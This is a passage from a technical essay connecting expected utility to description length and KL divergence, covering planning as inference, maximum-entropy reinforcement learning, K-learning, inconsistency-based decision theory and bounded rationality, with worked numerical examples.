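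This can matter a lot at the building site, because lumber can lie around in far more ways than it can form a house. If a house is worth one util and $\alpha=1$, the 1,020 states without a house contribute 1,020 to $Z$ and the 4 states with one contribute 8. The target model then gives a house a probability of less than 1 percent, even though the model comes from a preference for houses. It fits Wentworth's description, in which there is probably a house, only if $\alpha$ is above 7.99. Doubling the number of distinguishable piles of lumber raises this threshold by about one bit.

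If one tries to prevent this by sharing the original probability of $a$ equally among its eight versions, the code no longer ranks lotteries by expected utility. Each version has probability 1/56 and takes 5.81 bits. Its code is 4 bits longer than $b$'s, although their utilities differ by one util and $b$'s code is only one bit longer than $c$'s. The repair works only if one subtracts the extra 3 bits, which amounts to choosing a reference measure, as with continuous outcomes.

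### Fixed entropy

Wentworth finds his reading most interesting where the entropy of the outcome cannot be reduced, and gives thermodynamics as an example. His reading is exactly right in such cases. Suppose the outcome will have 1.38 bits of entropy whatever the agent does, but the agent can otherwise choose any distribution over $a$, $b$ and $c$. The agent can no longer make $c$ certain. The expected code length is 1.38 bits plus the divergence from the target model, so the agent does best by reproducing that model, which makes the divergence zero. This distribution also has the highest expected utility among those available.

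Fixing the entropy also determines the scale $\alpha$, which preferences leave open. If the unavoidable entropy is 0.96 bits, the best distribution is 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, which is the target model for $\alpha=2$. The lower this entropy, the larger the $\alpha$ at which the best distribution matches the target model.

The options usually differ in entropy, so Wentworth proposes enlarging the description of the outcome until their entropies are equal. Suppose an agent can let either a coin or a die decide something. The enlarged description includes the results of both a coin flip and a die roll, whichever the agent chooses. The choice determines only which result counts, so the total entropy is the same either way. The target model treats all values of the added results as equally likely, so they don't affect the comparison between options.

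In the running example, add a device that shows $a$, $b$ or $c$ with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. It always runs. The agent either takes $c$ regardless or takes whatever the device shows. A complete outcome now consists of what the agent gets and what the device showed, and its entropy is 1.38 bits in both cases. The enlarged target model gives each reading of the device a probability of 1/3, which adds $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits to every code length. The divergences are

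$$0.81+1.58-1.38\approx 1.01\quad\text{and}\quad 1.38+1.58-1.38\approx 1.58,$$

with $c$ for certain on the left. KL divergence alone now ranks the two options correctly, and they differ by 0.57 bits, exactly as their expected utilities differ by 0.57 utils.

Edouard Harris wrote out a general version in the comments, and Wentworth confirmed it. Harris adds an extra component that is independent of the original outcome and leaves that outcome's probabilities unchanged. The target model makes the extra component uniform. Expected code lengths then change only by a constant, but total entropy can still differ between choices. To keep it constant, the extra component's distribution has to vary with the choice, so that its entropy rises by exactly as much as the original outcome's falls. The coin and the die meet this requirement because the extra component can be whichever of the two the agent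 did not use.

So the construction works, but it takes something away from the intuitive reading. With $k$ possible values and a total entropy of $h$, the enlarged divergence is

$$H(P_\theta,Q_u)+\log_2 k-h,$$

which is the original expected code length plus a constant. KL divergence gives the right ranking because the padding has put back the term that it left out. And the part of the world that the agent cares about does not come to look like the model. The maximizer gets $c$ every time, while the target model gives $c$ a probability of 4/7. A better description is that the maximizer moves the randomness into the part of the world to which the target model is indifferent, as a refrigerator keeps its contents cold by heating the kitchen.

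### What a controller has to know

Wentworth hoped that the information-theoretic form would lead to new theorems about agents. He sketched one in a reply to a commenter: a subsystem whose choices don't depend on the rest of its environment can probably reduce the expected code length only so far, and would need something like knowledge to reduce it further.

For entropy, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a theorem of this kind. Let $X$ be the initial state of an environment, $A$ the controller's action and $X'$ the final state. The mutual information $I(X;A)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces the entropy of the initial state. A blind controller chooses its action without any information about $X$. If $\Delta$ is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller can achieve from any initial distribution, then every controller satisfies

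$$H(X)-H(X')\le \Delta+I(X;A).$$

To prove it, consider only the occasions on which the controller takes one particular action. On those occasions it acts like a blind controller that always takes that action, so the entropy falls by at most $\Delta$. Averaging over the actions gives $H(X|A)-H(X'|A)\le\Delta$. Adding $I(X;A)=H(X)-H(X|A)$ to both sides gives $H(X)-H(X'|A)\le\Delta+I(X;A)$. Since $H(X')\ge H(X'|A)$, it follows that $H(X)-H(X')\le\Delta+I(X;A)$.

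Suppose a lock's state is a string of five binary digits. If a controller guesses the state correctly, the lock resets to 00000, and otherwise nothing happens. A blind controller can remove at most 1 bit of entropy, which it does when the lock is equally likely to be at 00000 or 11111 and the guess is 11111. If all 32 states are equally likely, and a controller reads the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the fifth, the entropy falls from 5 bits to 2.83. By the theorem, this controller must have at least 1.17 bits of information about the lock, and it has 4.

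An optimizer in Wentworth's sense reduces expected code length, so the natural next step is to replace entropy with expected code length. The resulting inequality is true, but it would hold without the information term. The number of bits a controller saves is an average over pairs of an initial state and an action, and an average can't exceed its largest term. A blind controller achieves that largest term if it always takes the action in that pair and the system starts in the pair's state. In the lock example, suppose the code assigns 1 bit to 00000 and 5.95 bits to each of the other states. A controller that can read all five digits saves 4.80 bits on average if all states are equally likely. A blind controller that guesses 11111 saves 4.95 bits if the lock starts at 11111. The same argument doesn't work for entropy, because a lock in a known state already has zero entropy.

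Expected utility has the same problem because it is linear in the probabilities. Comparing controllers that face the same initial distribution avoids it. With all 32 states equally likely, a blind guess saves only 0.15 bits, and the controller that reads four digits saves 2.48. *Do-Divergence* proves a usable bound for Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. The paper compares what the demon achieves with what it would achieve by taking the same mix of actions without looking. The KL divergence between the two resulting distributions is at most the mutual information between the demon's actions and its observations. For the controller that reads four digits, the divergence is 1.64 bits. A controller can improve on the expected code length of its blind version only if these distributions differ, which requires some mutual information between its actions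 and its observations.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses program length to quantify the algorithmic information that a regulator must carry about the world when it succeeds in making the measured outcome compressible. The code there isn't chosen to express a goal, so "compressible" means something different than it does for Wentworth, whose code can give a shorter description to an irregular wall full of cubbyholes than to a blank one.

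### Selection theorems and a bounty

Having information about the environment is much less than having a model of the world and a plan. Wentworth's larger program concerns selection theorems, which *Selection Theorems* describes as results about which types of agent a selection process, such as evolution or training, will favor. One question in the program is whether agent-like behavior implies an agent-like internal architecture.

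In a 2022 comment under the post on description length, Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise statement and full proof of a theorem that Wentworth had not yet proved, or for a disproof together with a proof of a well-motivated weaker version. The theorem would show that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. Partial contributions would earn a share of the prize, which would fall to zero over about a year.

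In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth set out what he would accept as a solution. The steering must be robust, a condition that Kwa's statement left out. The search process must be a separable component that takes in a problem from a fairly broad range, returns a plan, and exchanges no other information with the rest of the system. Proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had a model and a goal would not count. By that standard, the identity between expected utility and code length is not progress on the problem, because it concerns only which outcomes a system brings about.

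Flint replied with an example of an agent whose beliefs are hard to separate from its planning. It samples several world models, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and improves its plan a little under each model in proportion to the score. It then repeats this with new samples. In the long run it should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first works out its beliefs and then plans, but its memory never contains a model that represents its overall beliefs. Flint concluded that the best agents need not have separate parts for beliefs and planning, and suggested looking for a proof that the most efficient ones do. The claim about efficient agents seems more promising, because a limit on computation gives a system a reason to store a model and reuse it, and Wentworth had already tied the separation to compression arguments.

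When another reader asked about the bounty, Kwa pointed to Wentworth's clarification and said he had heard that the problem might go onto a prize platform, though he didn't know when. Under its original terms, the prize would have expired in 2023. An AI Safety Camp project, reported in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), was too short for the researchers to find and prove a version of the theorem. In a later page, *Agent structure problem*, the same researchers still classify the claim as a "pre-formal conjecture".

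### A coherence theorem without probabilities

Wentworth also hoped for information-theoretic coherence theorems. Coherence theorems are meant to show that an agent must either act as if it maximized expected utility or defeat its own purposes. Such arguments usually use money as a measuring stick, and he imagined using a shortage of entropy instead. The existing theorems are contested. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the usual candidates shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it doesn't maximize expected utility.

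Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a small theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). In their setting, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and only the state at the final time has value. They show that some ways of acting are optimal only in the trivial case where all final states are equally good. One example is an agent that could move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. If staying in $a$ is optimal, no final state is better than $a$. The same holds for every other state, so all must have the same value.

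The general proof works backwards from the final states. An earlier state has the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. Suppose two states offer the same pair of next steps, and the agent takes one step from the first state and the other step from the second. Then both steps must be equally valuable, and so must the final states they lead to. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, they must all have the same value, which is the trivial case. Otherwise, we can rank the groups of equally valuable final states by the agent's choices and use the ranks as values. The agent's behavior is optimal for these values.

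The last step requires a slightly broader definition of inconsistency than the post gives. Suppose an agent has one move left. From $a$ it can stay or go to $b$, from $b$ it can stay or go to $c$, and from $c$ it can stay or go to $a$. If it always stays, then $a$ is at least as good as $b$, $b$ is at least as good as $c$, and $c$ is at least as good as $a$, so all three must be equally good. But no two states offer the same pair of options, so the pairwise test detects no inconsistency. The theorem holds if such cycles also count as inconsistent.

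The paper calls its theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty, and notes that the proof would break if the agent were unsure of the current state. The lack of uncertainty also separates the theorem from description length. Numbering the final states in order gives their ranking but not the sizes of the gaps between them. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 fit the agent's choices as well as utilities of 0, 1 and 100. With $\alpha=1$, the first set gives $c$ a probability of 4/7 in the target model, and the second gives it a probability of almost exactly 1. Telling the two apart would require observing the agent's choices between lotteries, and this setting has no lotteries.

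## Planning as inference: reward treated as evidence

In the toy coherence theorem, an agent moves through a sequence of states with no randomness, and only the final state has value. Control theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act) deal with the general case, where rewards can arrive at every step and the same action can lead to different states. One family of methods in these fields chooses actions by computing conditional probabilities. Researchers write reward as a log-probability, suppose that every step went well, and work out which actions were then probable. In the simplest case, an agent that follows the result reproduces the target model instead of maximizing expected utility. Much of the theory is about how to get from this result to expected utility maximization.

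### The optimality variable

At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The dynamics $p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$ give the probability of each next state, and a policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of all states and actions up to the last step, $T$. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the terms used so far, the trajectory is the outcome, its total reward is the utility, and the policy is the choice $\theta$.

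Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard construction. It adds to each step a variable $O_t$ that is 1 if the step is "optimal" and 0 if not, with

$$p(O_t=1\,|\,s_t,a_t)=2^{\alpha r(s_t,a_t)}.$$

Levine uses powers of $e$ rather than 2. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so rewards can't be positive, but subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures that none are. With $\alpha=1$, a step whose reward is −2 after this subtraction is optimal with probability $2^{-2} = 1/4$.

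Nobody ever observes $O_t$. One can think of it as a filter on simulated runs. Let a computer choose actions at random, and after each step let it continue with probability $2^{\alpha r}$ and otherwise throw the run away. Runs with high rewards survive more often. Among the survivors, the probability of a trajectory is

$$p(\tau\,|\,O_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\; p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\cdot 2^{\alpha\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)}.$$

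The rewards add in the exponent because the survival probabilities multiply. If the dynamics are deterministic, the factors before the exponential are the same for every possible trajectory, and the distribution is exactly the target model for total reward. If the dynamics are stochastic, they are the reference measure.

The simulation is unnecessary, because the policy among the survivors can be computed backwards from the last step. Let $\beta_t(s,a)$ be the probability that every step from $t$ onward is optimal if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\beta_t(s)$ be its average over all actions. These quantities, called backward messages, satisfy

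$$\beta_t(s,a)=2^{\alpha r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\beta_{t+1}(s'),$$

where the sum is replaced by 1 at the last step. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given optimality is proportional to its message.

Suppose an agent enters a left or right corridor, which gives no reward, and then opens one of four doors. On the left, one door gives a reward of 2 and the other three give nothing. On the right, every door gives a reward of 1. After subtracting 2 from each door's reward, with $\alpha=1$, the best door on the left is optimal with probability 1, the other three on the left with probability 1/4 each, and each door on the right with probability 1/2. These probabilities average 7/16 on the left and 8/16 on the right, so under the inferred policy the agent goes right with probability 8/15, although the best door is on the left. The trajectory through the best door is still the most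 probable one, at 4/15, but the four trajectories on the right have probability 2/15 each, for a total of 8/15.

Levine traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the states of a system also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In 2003 Hagai Attias planned with a method used to infer unseen states from observations in hidden Markov models. Emanuel Todorov (2006) found a class of problems in which the agent in effect picks the next state directly, and the equations for the values become linear after exponentiation. Hilbert Kappen developed a continuous-time version, and Marc Toussaint adapted an approximate message-passing algorithm to planning. Brian Ziebart worked on the inverse problem, inferring people's rewards from their behavior. The derivations differ, but Levine's tutorial shows that they share the same basic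 framework and objective.

### Conditioning on luck

When the dynamics are stochastic, exact conditioning can favor the wrong action. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 3 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The safe action is better because its expected reward is 1, compared with 0.75 for the risky one.

With $\alpha=1$ and 3 subtracted from each reward, the filter keeps a safe run with probability 1/4. It always keeps a risky run that wins and keeps one that loses with probability 1/8, so it keeps a risky run with overall probability $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac18=\tfrac{11}{32}$. If the computer tries both actions equally often, 11 in 19 of the kept runs are risky, so the inferred policy chooses the risky action 58 percent of the time.

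This happens because the filter also favors lucky runs. Of the risky runs that pass it, 73 percent won, although the real chance of winning is 25 percent. An agent that adopts the inferred policy still has only a 25 percent chance of winning when it takes the risky action. It earns 0.86 on average, slightly less than if it chose between the two actions by tossing a fair coin. Levine compares the mistake to assuming that the agent can influence the dynamics, subject to a penalty for departing from the true ones.

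### Holding the dynamics fixed

The remedy is to consider only distributions that the agent can really bring about. A policy $\pi$ produces the trajectory distribution

$$P_\pi(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t|s_t).$$

Among these, look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution of survivors. The dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel in the logarithm of their ratio. What remains is

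$$D\bigl(P_\pi\,\|\,p(\cdot|O_{1:T}=1)\bigr)=\log_2 Z-\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t\Bigl[\alpha\, r(s_t,a_t)+H\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $Z$ normalizes the distribution of survivors and does not depend on the policy. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which is to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t\Bigl[r(s_t,a_t)+\tfrac1\alpha H\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

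The agent gets its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. In statistics, fitting a restricted family of distributions this way is called variational inference.

The best policy again comes from working backwards. At the last step, the agent's objective in state $s$ equals

$$\tfrac1\alpha\log_2 Z_s-\tfrac1\alpha D\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,2^{\alpha r(s,\cdot)}/Z_s\bigr),\qquad Z_s=\sum_a 2^{\alpha r(s,a)}.$$

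The divergence is zero if the agent samples its action from the target model for that state, and the objective is then $\tfrac1\alpha\log_2 Z_s$. Earlier steps work the same way, except that an action's value $Q$ also includes the expected value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\tfrac1\alpha\log_2\sum_a 2^{\alpha Q(s,a)},$$

$$\pi(a|s)=2^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}.$$

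$V$ is a soft maximum of the $Q$ values. With $n$ actions, it lies between the highest $Q$ and that $Q$ plus $\tfrac1\alpha\log_2 n$. In a single choice, the normalizing constant cancels because it is the same for every option. In planning, each state has its own constant, whose logarithm measures the value of reaching that state.

Exact conditioning uses almost the same equations, but it replaces the average in $Q$ with $\tfrac1\alpha\log_2\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)2^{\alpha V(s')}$, which gives high values far more weight than their probability. With $\alpha=1$, this makes the risky action worth $\log_2 2.75\approx 1.46$. The safe action is worth 1 either way. With the dynamics fixed, the risky action is worth its true expected value, 0.75, so the agent takes it with probability $2^{0.75}/(2^{0.75}+2)$, or 46 percent.

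As $\alpha$ grows, the bonus shrinks and the agent approaches ordinary maximization of expected reward. Levine describes this as a temperature, $1/\alpha$, going to zero. Under exact conditioning, raising $\alpha$ makes things worse:

| Scale α | Risky action, exact conditioning | Risky action, dynamics fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 51% | 48% |
| 1 | 58% | 46% |
| 2 | 81% | 41% |
| 4 | 98% | 33% |
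| 16 | over 99% | 6% |

The order of the arguments in the divergence also matters. Suppose the actions −1 and +1 have high reward, 0 has low reward, and the policy must have a single peak. Maximum-entropy learning puts the peak near one of the high-reward actions. Some other methods weight sampled actions by their reward and fit the policy to them, which minimizes the divergence with its arguments reversed. The best fit then peaks at 0, the action with the lowest reward.

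### What the entropy bonus rewards

Levine gives several practical reasons for keeping the bonus. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot whose reward depended on its speed but not its direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a robot that runs in one arbitrary direction, while the best maximum-entropy policy is equally likely to run in any direction. That policy is a better starting point for later training on a particular task. Robots trained this way also coped well with unexpected disturbances, though as of 2018 no detailed theory explained why.

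The corridor example shows how the bonus can mislead. The dynamics are deterministic, so holding them fixed changes nothing. With the original rewards and $\alpha=1$, the soft values are $\log_2 7\approx 2.81$ for the left corridor and $\log_2 8=3$ for the right. The right corridor's value is higher because it has four equally good doors, although the agent will open only one. The agent gets an average reward of 1.07, out of a possible 2. At $\alpha=4$, it goes left 80 percent of the time and its average reward rises to 1.78.

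Levine distinguishes this objective from entropy regularization, a common technique that makes the policy more random in the states the agent visits but doesn't steer the agent toward states where it can be random. In the corridors, such an agent would choose doors with the same probabilities but would compare the corridors by reward alone, so it would favor the left, which averages 1.14, over the right, which averages 1. Whether the full bonus is a mistake depends on the task. If doors sometimes jam, a corridor with four good doors has an advantage that the stated rewards leave out, but if they never jam, the agent gives up reward for options it doesn't need.

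### Which type of inference planning is

Researchers use "planning as inference" to mean different calculations. Marginal inference sums over all trajectories, as the filter does. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over the states that might occur along the way. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) argue that planning under uncertain dynamics is a type of inference distinct from all three.

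Their comparison starts from a general fact about sums. For any positive function $f$ of trajectories,

$$\log_2\sum_\tau f(\tau)=\max_q\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_q[\log_2 f(\tau)]+H(q)\Bigr),$$

where $q$ ranges over all distributions. This is the information inequality in another form. With $f$ equal to the dynamics times $2^{\lambda R}$, where $R$ is total reward and $\lambda$ a positive number, each type of inference maximizes

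$$F_\lambda(q)=\tfrac1\lambda\bigl(-E_\lambda(q)+H^{\text{type}}(q)\bigr).$$

The energy $E_\lambda(q)$, which is $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log_2 f]$, is the same for all of them. Only the entropy term differs.

The last column shows how the types of inference differ by giving the value each assigns to a small game with $\lambda=1$. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then calls heads or tails, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct call. The best plan is to call the side it sees, which always earns a reward of 1.

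| Type of inference | Entropy term | Coin game |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, no prior over actions | $H(s_1)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)$ | 1.58 |
| Planning | $H(s_1)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ | 1 |
| Marginal MAP | $H(s_1)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)-H(a_1,a_2,\ldots)$ | 0.58 |
| Marginal, $n$ equally likely actions | $H(s_1)+\sum_t \bigl(H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)-\log_2 n\bigr)$ | 0.58 |
| MAP | 0 | 0 |

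Marginal MAP undervalues the game because it fixes the call before the coin lands. MAP also penalizes the plan for the improbability of the coin toss it selects. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that marginal MAP never exceeds planning, and that MAP and marginal inference with equally likely actions never exceed marginal MAP. If the dynamics are deterministic, MAP, marginal MAP and planning agree. Marginal MAP is thus the tightest of the usual lower bounds, but it is also the hardest to compute. It is NP-hard even on simple tree-shaped models, whereas planning is tractable when the number of states is manageable.

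Theorem 1 in the paper justifies the entry for planning. Define the best exponential utility as

$$F_\lambda=\tfrac1\lambda\log_2\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[2^{\lambda R}\bigr].$$

The theorem states that $F_\lambda$ is the maximum of $F_\lambda(q)$ with the planning entropy, that this maximization is concave (so a search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global), and that the best policy is $q(a_t|s_t)$ for the best $q$. The proof starts by writing the expectation as a sum over trajectories, with the policy as one of the factors, and applying the general fact about sums. The policy then contributes $\mathbb{E}_q[\log_2\pi(a_t|s_t)]$ at each step, which reaches its maximum of $-H(a_t|s_t)$ when $\pi$ equals $q(a_t|s_t)$. Adding this negative term to $H(s_{t+1},a_t|s_t)$ leaves $H(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$, so the planning entropy includes the randomness of the world but not that of the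 agent.

Exponential utility still favors risk. One can see how much by writing the same objective as

$$F_\lambda(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[R]-\tfrac1\lambda\,D_{\text{dyn}}(q),$$

where $D_{\text{dyn}}(q)$ is the expected divergence of the dynamics under $q$ from the real dynamics. A planner may imagine better luck than it will have, at a price of $1/\lambda$ per bit. For the risky action at $\lambda=1$, the best bargain is to imagine winning 73 percent of the time. That raises the expected reward to 2.18 at a cost of 0.72, for a total of 1.46, which beats the safe action. Once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.38, imagined luck is too expensive and the safe action comes out ahead.

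As $\lambda$ goes to zero, any departure from the real dynamics becomes infinitely expensive. Only expected reward is left, and the problem turns into a linear program. Its unknowns are the probabilities $q(s_t,a_t)$ that the agent is in a given state and takes a given action at time $t$. They must be non-negative, match the starting distribution, and satisfy

$$\sum_{a}q(s_{t+1},a)=\sum_{s_t,a_t}p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,q(s_t,a_t),$$

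so that as much probability leaves each state as enters it. The program maximizes the sum of the rewards weighted by these probabilities. Operations researchers already knew it as a way to solve such decision problems.

The scale $\alpha$ and the risk parameter $\lambda$ therefore have different effects. A low $\alpha$ makes the policy random, and a high $\lambda$ makes the planner overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Exact conditioning forces the two to be equal, which is why raising $\alpha$ didn't help with the risky action. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning keeps $\alpha$ finite and takes $\lambda$ to zero. The paper's appendix formalizes the link by mixing the marginal and planning entropies, with weight $\lambda/\alpha$ on the marginal one.

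### Tests on large planning problems

In many real problems, the state has many small parts. Thirty on-off switches already have more than a billion joint states, too many for an exact solution. For such problems, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues developed value belief propagation, which passes messages between the parts and optimizes an approximation of the planning objective, but isn't guaranteed to converge. They also derived a linear program that gives an upper bound on the best expected reward.

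The first test used 5,000 artificial problems, small enough for exact calculation, with the randomness of their dynamics graded from 0 to 1. In the highly random problems, value belief propagation estimated the best utility and chose the next action better than the other types of inference, even when those were computed exactly. In the nearly deterministic problems, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better because they are close to correct there and have no approximation error. In another test, the agent could give up some reward to make its surroundings require less reaction to events. Value belief propagation didn't make the change and earned 1, while a planner based on marginal MAP did and earned 0.33.

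The third test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each, episodes of 40 steps, and 30 simulations per problem. In the four domains with randomness below 0.05, value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing methods. In Game of Life and SysAdmin, where randomness was 0.18 and 0.23, the new methods had a clear advantage over SOGBOFA-LC, a strong planner that approximates marginal MAP. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence from the competition is limited because only two domains had much randomness, and neither reached the levels at which value belief propagation dominated in the artificial problems.

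### Uncertainty that the agent can reduce

All of this assumes that the agent knows the dynamics and rewards. A reinforcement learner usually doesn't, and has to try actions partly to find out what they do. Levine lists a natural exploration strategy among the benefits of the entropy bonus. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu object that the usual framework ignores the agent's uncertainty about its environment, so the framework's "posterior" over optimal actions has no general connection to the probability that an action is best.

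Their example has $N$ actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. Over many rounds, the sensible course is to try action 2 once and then stick with whichever action is best. If both possibilities are equally likely, the agent's total reward is 1.5 lower on average than if it had known the answer from the start, because half the time it gets −2 instead of 1 in the first round.

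Soft Q-learning, the standard algorithm from the inference framework, uses the expected reward of action 2, which is 0. Raising $\alpha$ then makes the informative action rarer. The authors' remedy is K-learning, which averages $2^{\alpha Q}$ over the environments the agent considers possible, where $Q$ is the best achievable expected reward in each after taking the action. For action 2 with $\alpha=1$, this average is $\tfrac12\cdot 4+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\approx 2.1$, slightly above the 2 for action 1. With ten actions, the chance of trying action 2 in the first round is:

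| Scale α | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 47% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 93% |

This same optimism made exact conditioning overvalue the risky action, but K-learning applies it only to what the agent doesn't know. Although playing a lottery repeatedly doesn't change its odds, trying action 2 once resolves the agent's uncertainty about it. Optimism about something the agent can learn leads it to gather information.

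In larger problems the exact average is hard to compute, so K-learning uses an upper bound. It adds to each expected reward a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats the action, and it sets a schedule for $\alpha$. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that at every state

$$V^K\ge\mathbb{E}[V^*]+\tfrac1\alpha D\bigl(P^*\,\|\,\pi^K\bigr),$$

where $V^K$ and $\pi^K$ are the value and policy of K-learning, $V^*$ is the true best value, and $P^*$ gives the probability that each action is best. The divergence would be infinite if the policy never took an action that might be best, so K-learning can't rule such an action out.

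When the two possibilities are equally likely, K-learning loses at most 2.2 in their example. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment at random and acts as if it were the true one, loses 2. Soft Q-learning's loss grows in proportion to $N$ even at its best setting.

Another test of the algorithms used DeepSea, an $N\times N$ grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time and finds the only positive reward by going right at every step. Each step to the right incurs a small penalty, so an agent without directed exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes, or about a million for $N=20$. Thompson sampling and K-learning scaled well to larger grids, but soft Q-learning did not. The pattern was the same when small neural networks replaced tables of values.

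The objection applies to the claim that the entropy bonus handles exploration, not to planning in a known environment. The example seems decisive against that claim, since no setting of $\alpha$ fixes the problem. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms from the inference framework can do extremely well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. They left open whether K-learning works in large, complex domains.

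### Acting to remove an inconsistency

A more recent approach drops the requirement that beliefs and goals fit into one consistent probability model. *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency* (Richardson, 2024) develops probabilistic dependency graphs, which can hold contradictory pieces of probabilistic information. A graph's inconsistency is the smallest total conflict that any single distribution $\mu$ has with all the pieces. In the simplest version, the conflict with each piece is a KL divergence, weighted by the agent's confidence in that piece.

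*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) applies this to decisions. Its graph contains a belief $p(s)$ about the state of the world, a model of how state and action produce an outcome, and a utility function $u$. These parts alone do not make high utility better than low, so the paper adds a piece that plays the role of the optimality variable, an event whose probability is proportional to the exponential of utility. The agent takes this event to have occurred. The paper describes the added piece as a part of the mind called Faith, which disbelieves bad outcomes.

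Let $\beta_p$ be the confidence in the belief about the world and $\beta_b$ the weight on Faith. If state and action settle the outcome, then up to a constant the inconsistency of choosing action $a$ is

$$\min_\mu\Bigl(\beta_p D(\mu\,\|\,p)-\beta_b\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[u]\Bigr)=-\beta_p\log_2\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[2^{(\beta_b/\beta_p)u}\bigr].$$

This is the exponential utility from planning with its sign reversed, and $\beta_b/\beta_p$ replaces $\lambda$. With equal weights, the agent chooses the risky action over the safe one. It chooses the safe action only if its confidence in the odds is more than about 2.6 times the weight on Faith.

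Samiei and colleagues prove that when confidence in the belief is infinite and the weight on Faith is finite, the actions that minimize inconsistency are those that maximize expected utility. They also prove that when the weight on Faith is infinite and confidence in the belief is finite, the actions that minimize inconsistency are those with the best possible result in the most favorable state, however improbable that state is.

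They point out that an agent can remove a conflict between its beliefs, preferences and actions by acting differently, by learning to like what it has, or by coming to believe that things are better than they are. Such wishful thinking may lead to more inconsistency later, so they see good reason to stop the agent from adjusting its beliefs to suit its wishes. Infinite confidence in $p$ prevents this adjustment, as does holding the dynamics fixed in reinforcement learning. The person who builds the model imposes this restriction, since minimizing inconsistency doesn't by itself distinguish an agent that improves its situation from one that only imagines a better one.

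## Bounded rationality: utility minus the cost of information

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the policy is random because the objective includes an entropy bonus, and a large enough $\alpha$ makes the randomness negligible. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat similar randomness as a sign that an agent lacks the resources to find the best option. They give the example of an antelope that would probably be eaten by a predator before it could compare all the possible escape paths.

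### The free-energy objective

An agent in this theory starts from a prior policy $P_0(x)$, the probabilities with which it would choose if it had no resources to deliberate. Deliberation turns this into a final policy $P(x)$, at a price of $1/\alpha$ utils per bit of KL divergence. If each option leads to one outcome $x$, the free-energy objective is

$$F(P)=\sum_x P(x)\,u(x)-\frac1\alpha D(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

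The name comes from thermodynamics, and active inference has a free energy of its own with a different interpretation. To find the best policy, define

$$P^*(x)=\frac{P_0(x)\,2^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z_0},\qquad Z_0=\sum_x P_0(x)\,2^{\alpha u(x)}.$$

Unlike the $Z$ of the target model, $Z_0$ weights each term by the prior. Solving the first equation for $u(x)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

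$$F(P)=\frac1\alpha\log_2 Z_0-\frac1\alpha D(P\,\|\,P^*).$$

As in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the best policy makes the divergence zero. This policy is proportional to the prior times the exponentiated utility, and its net value is $\tfrac1\alpha\log_2 Z_0$.

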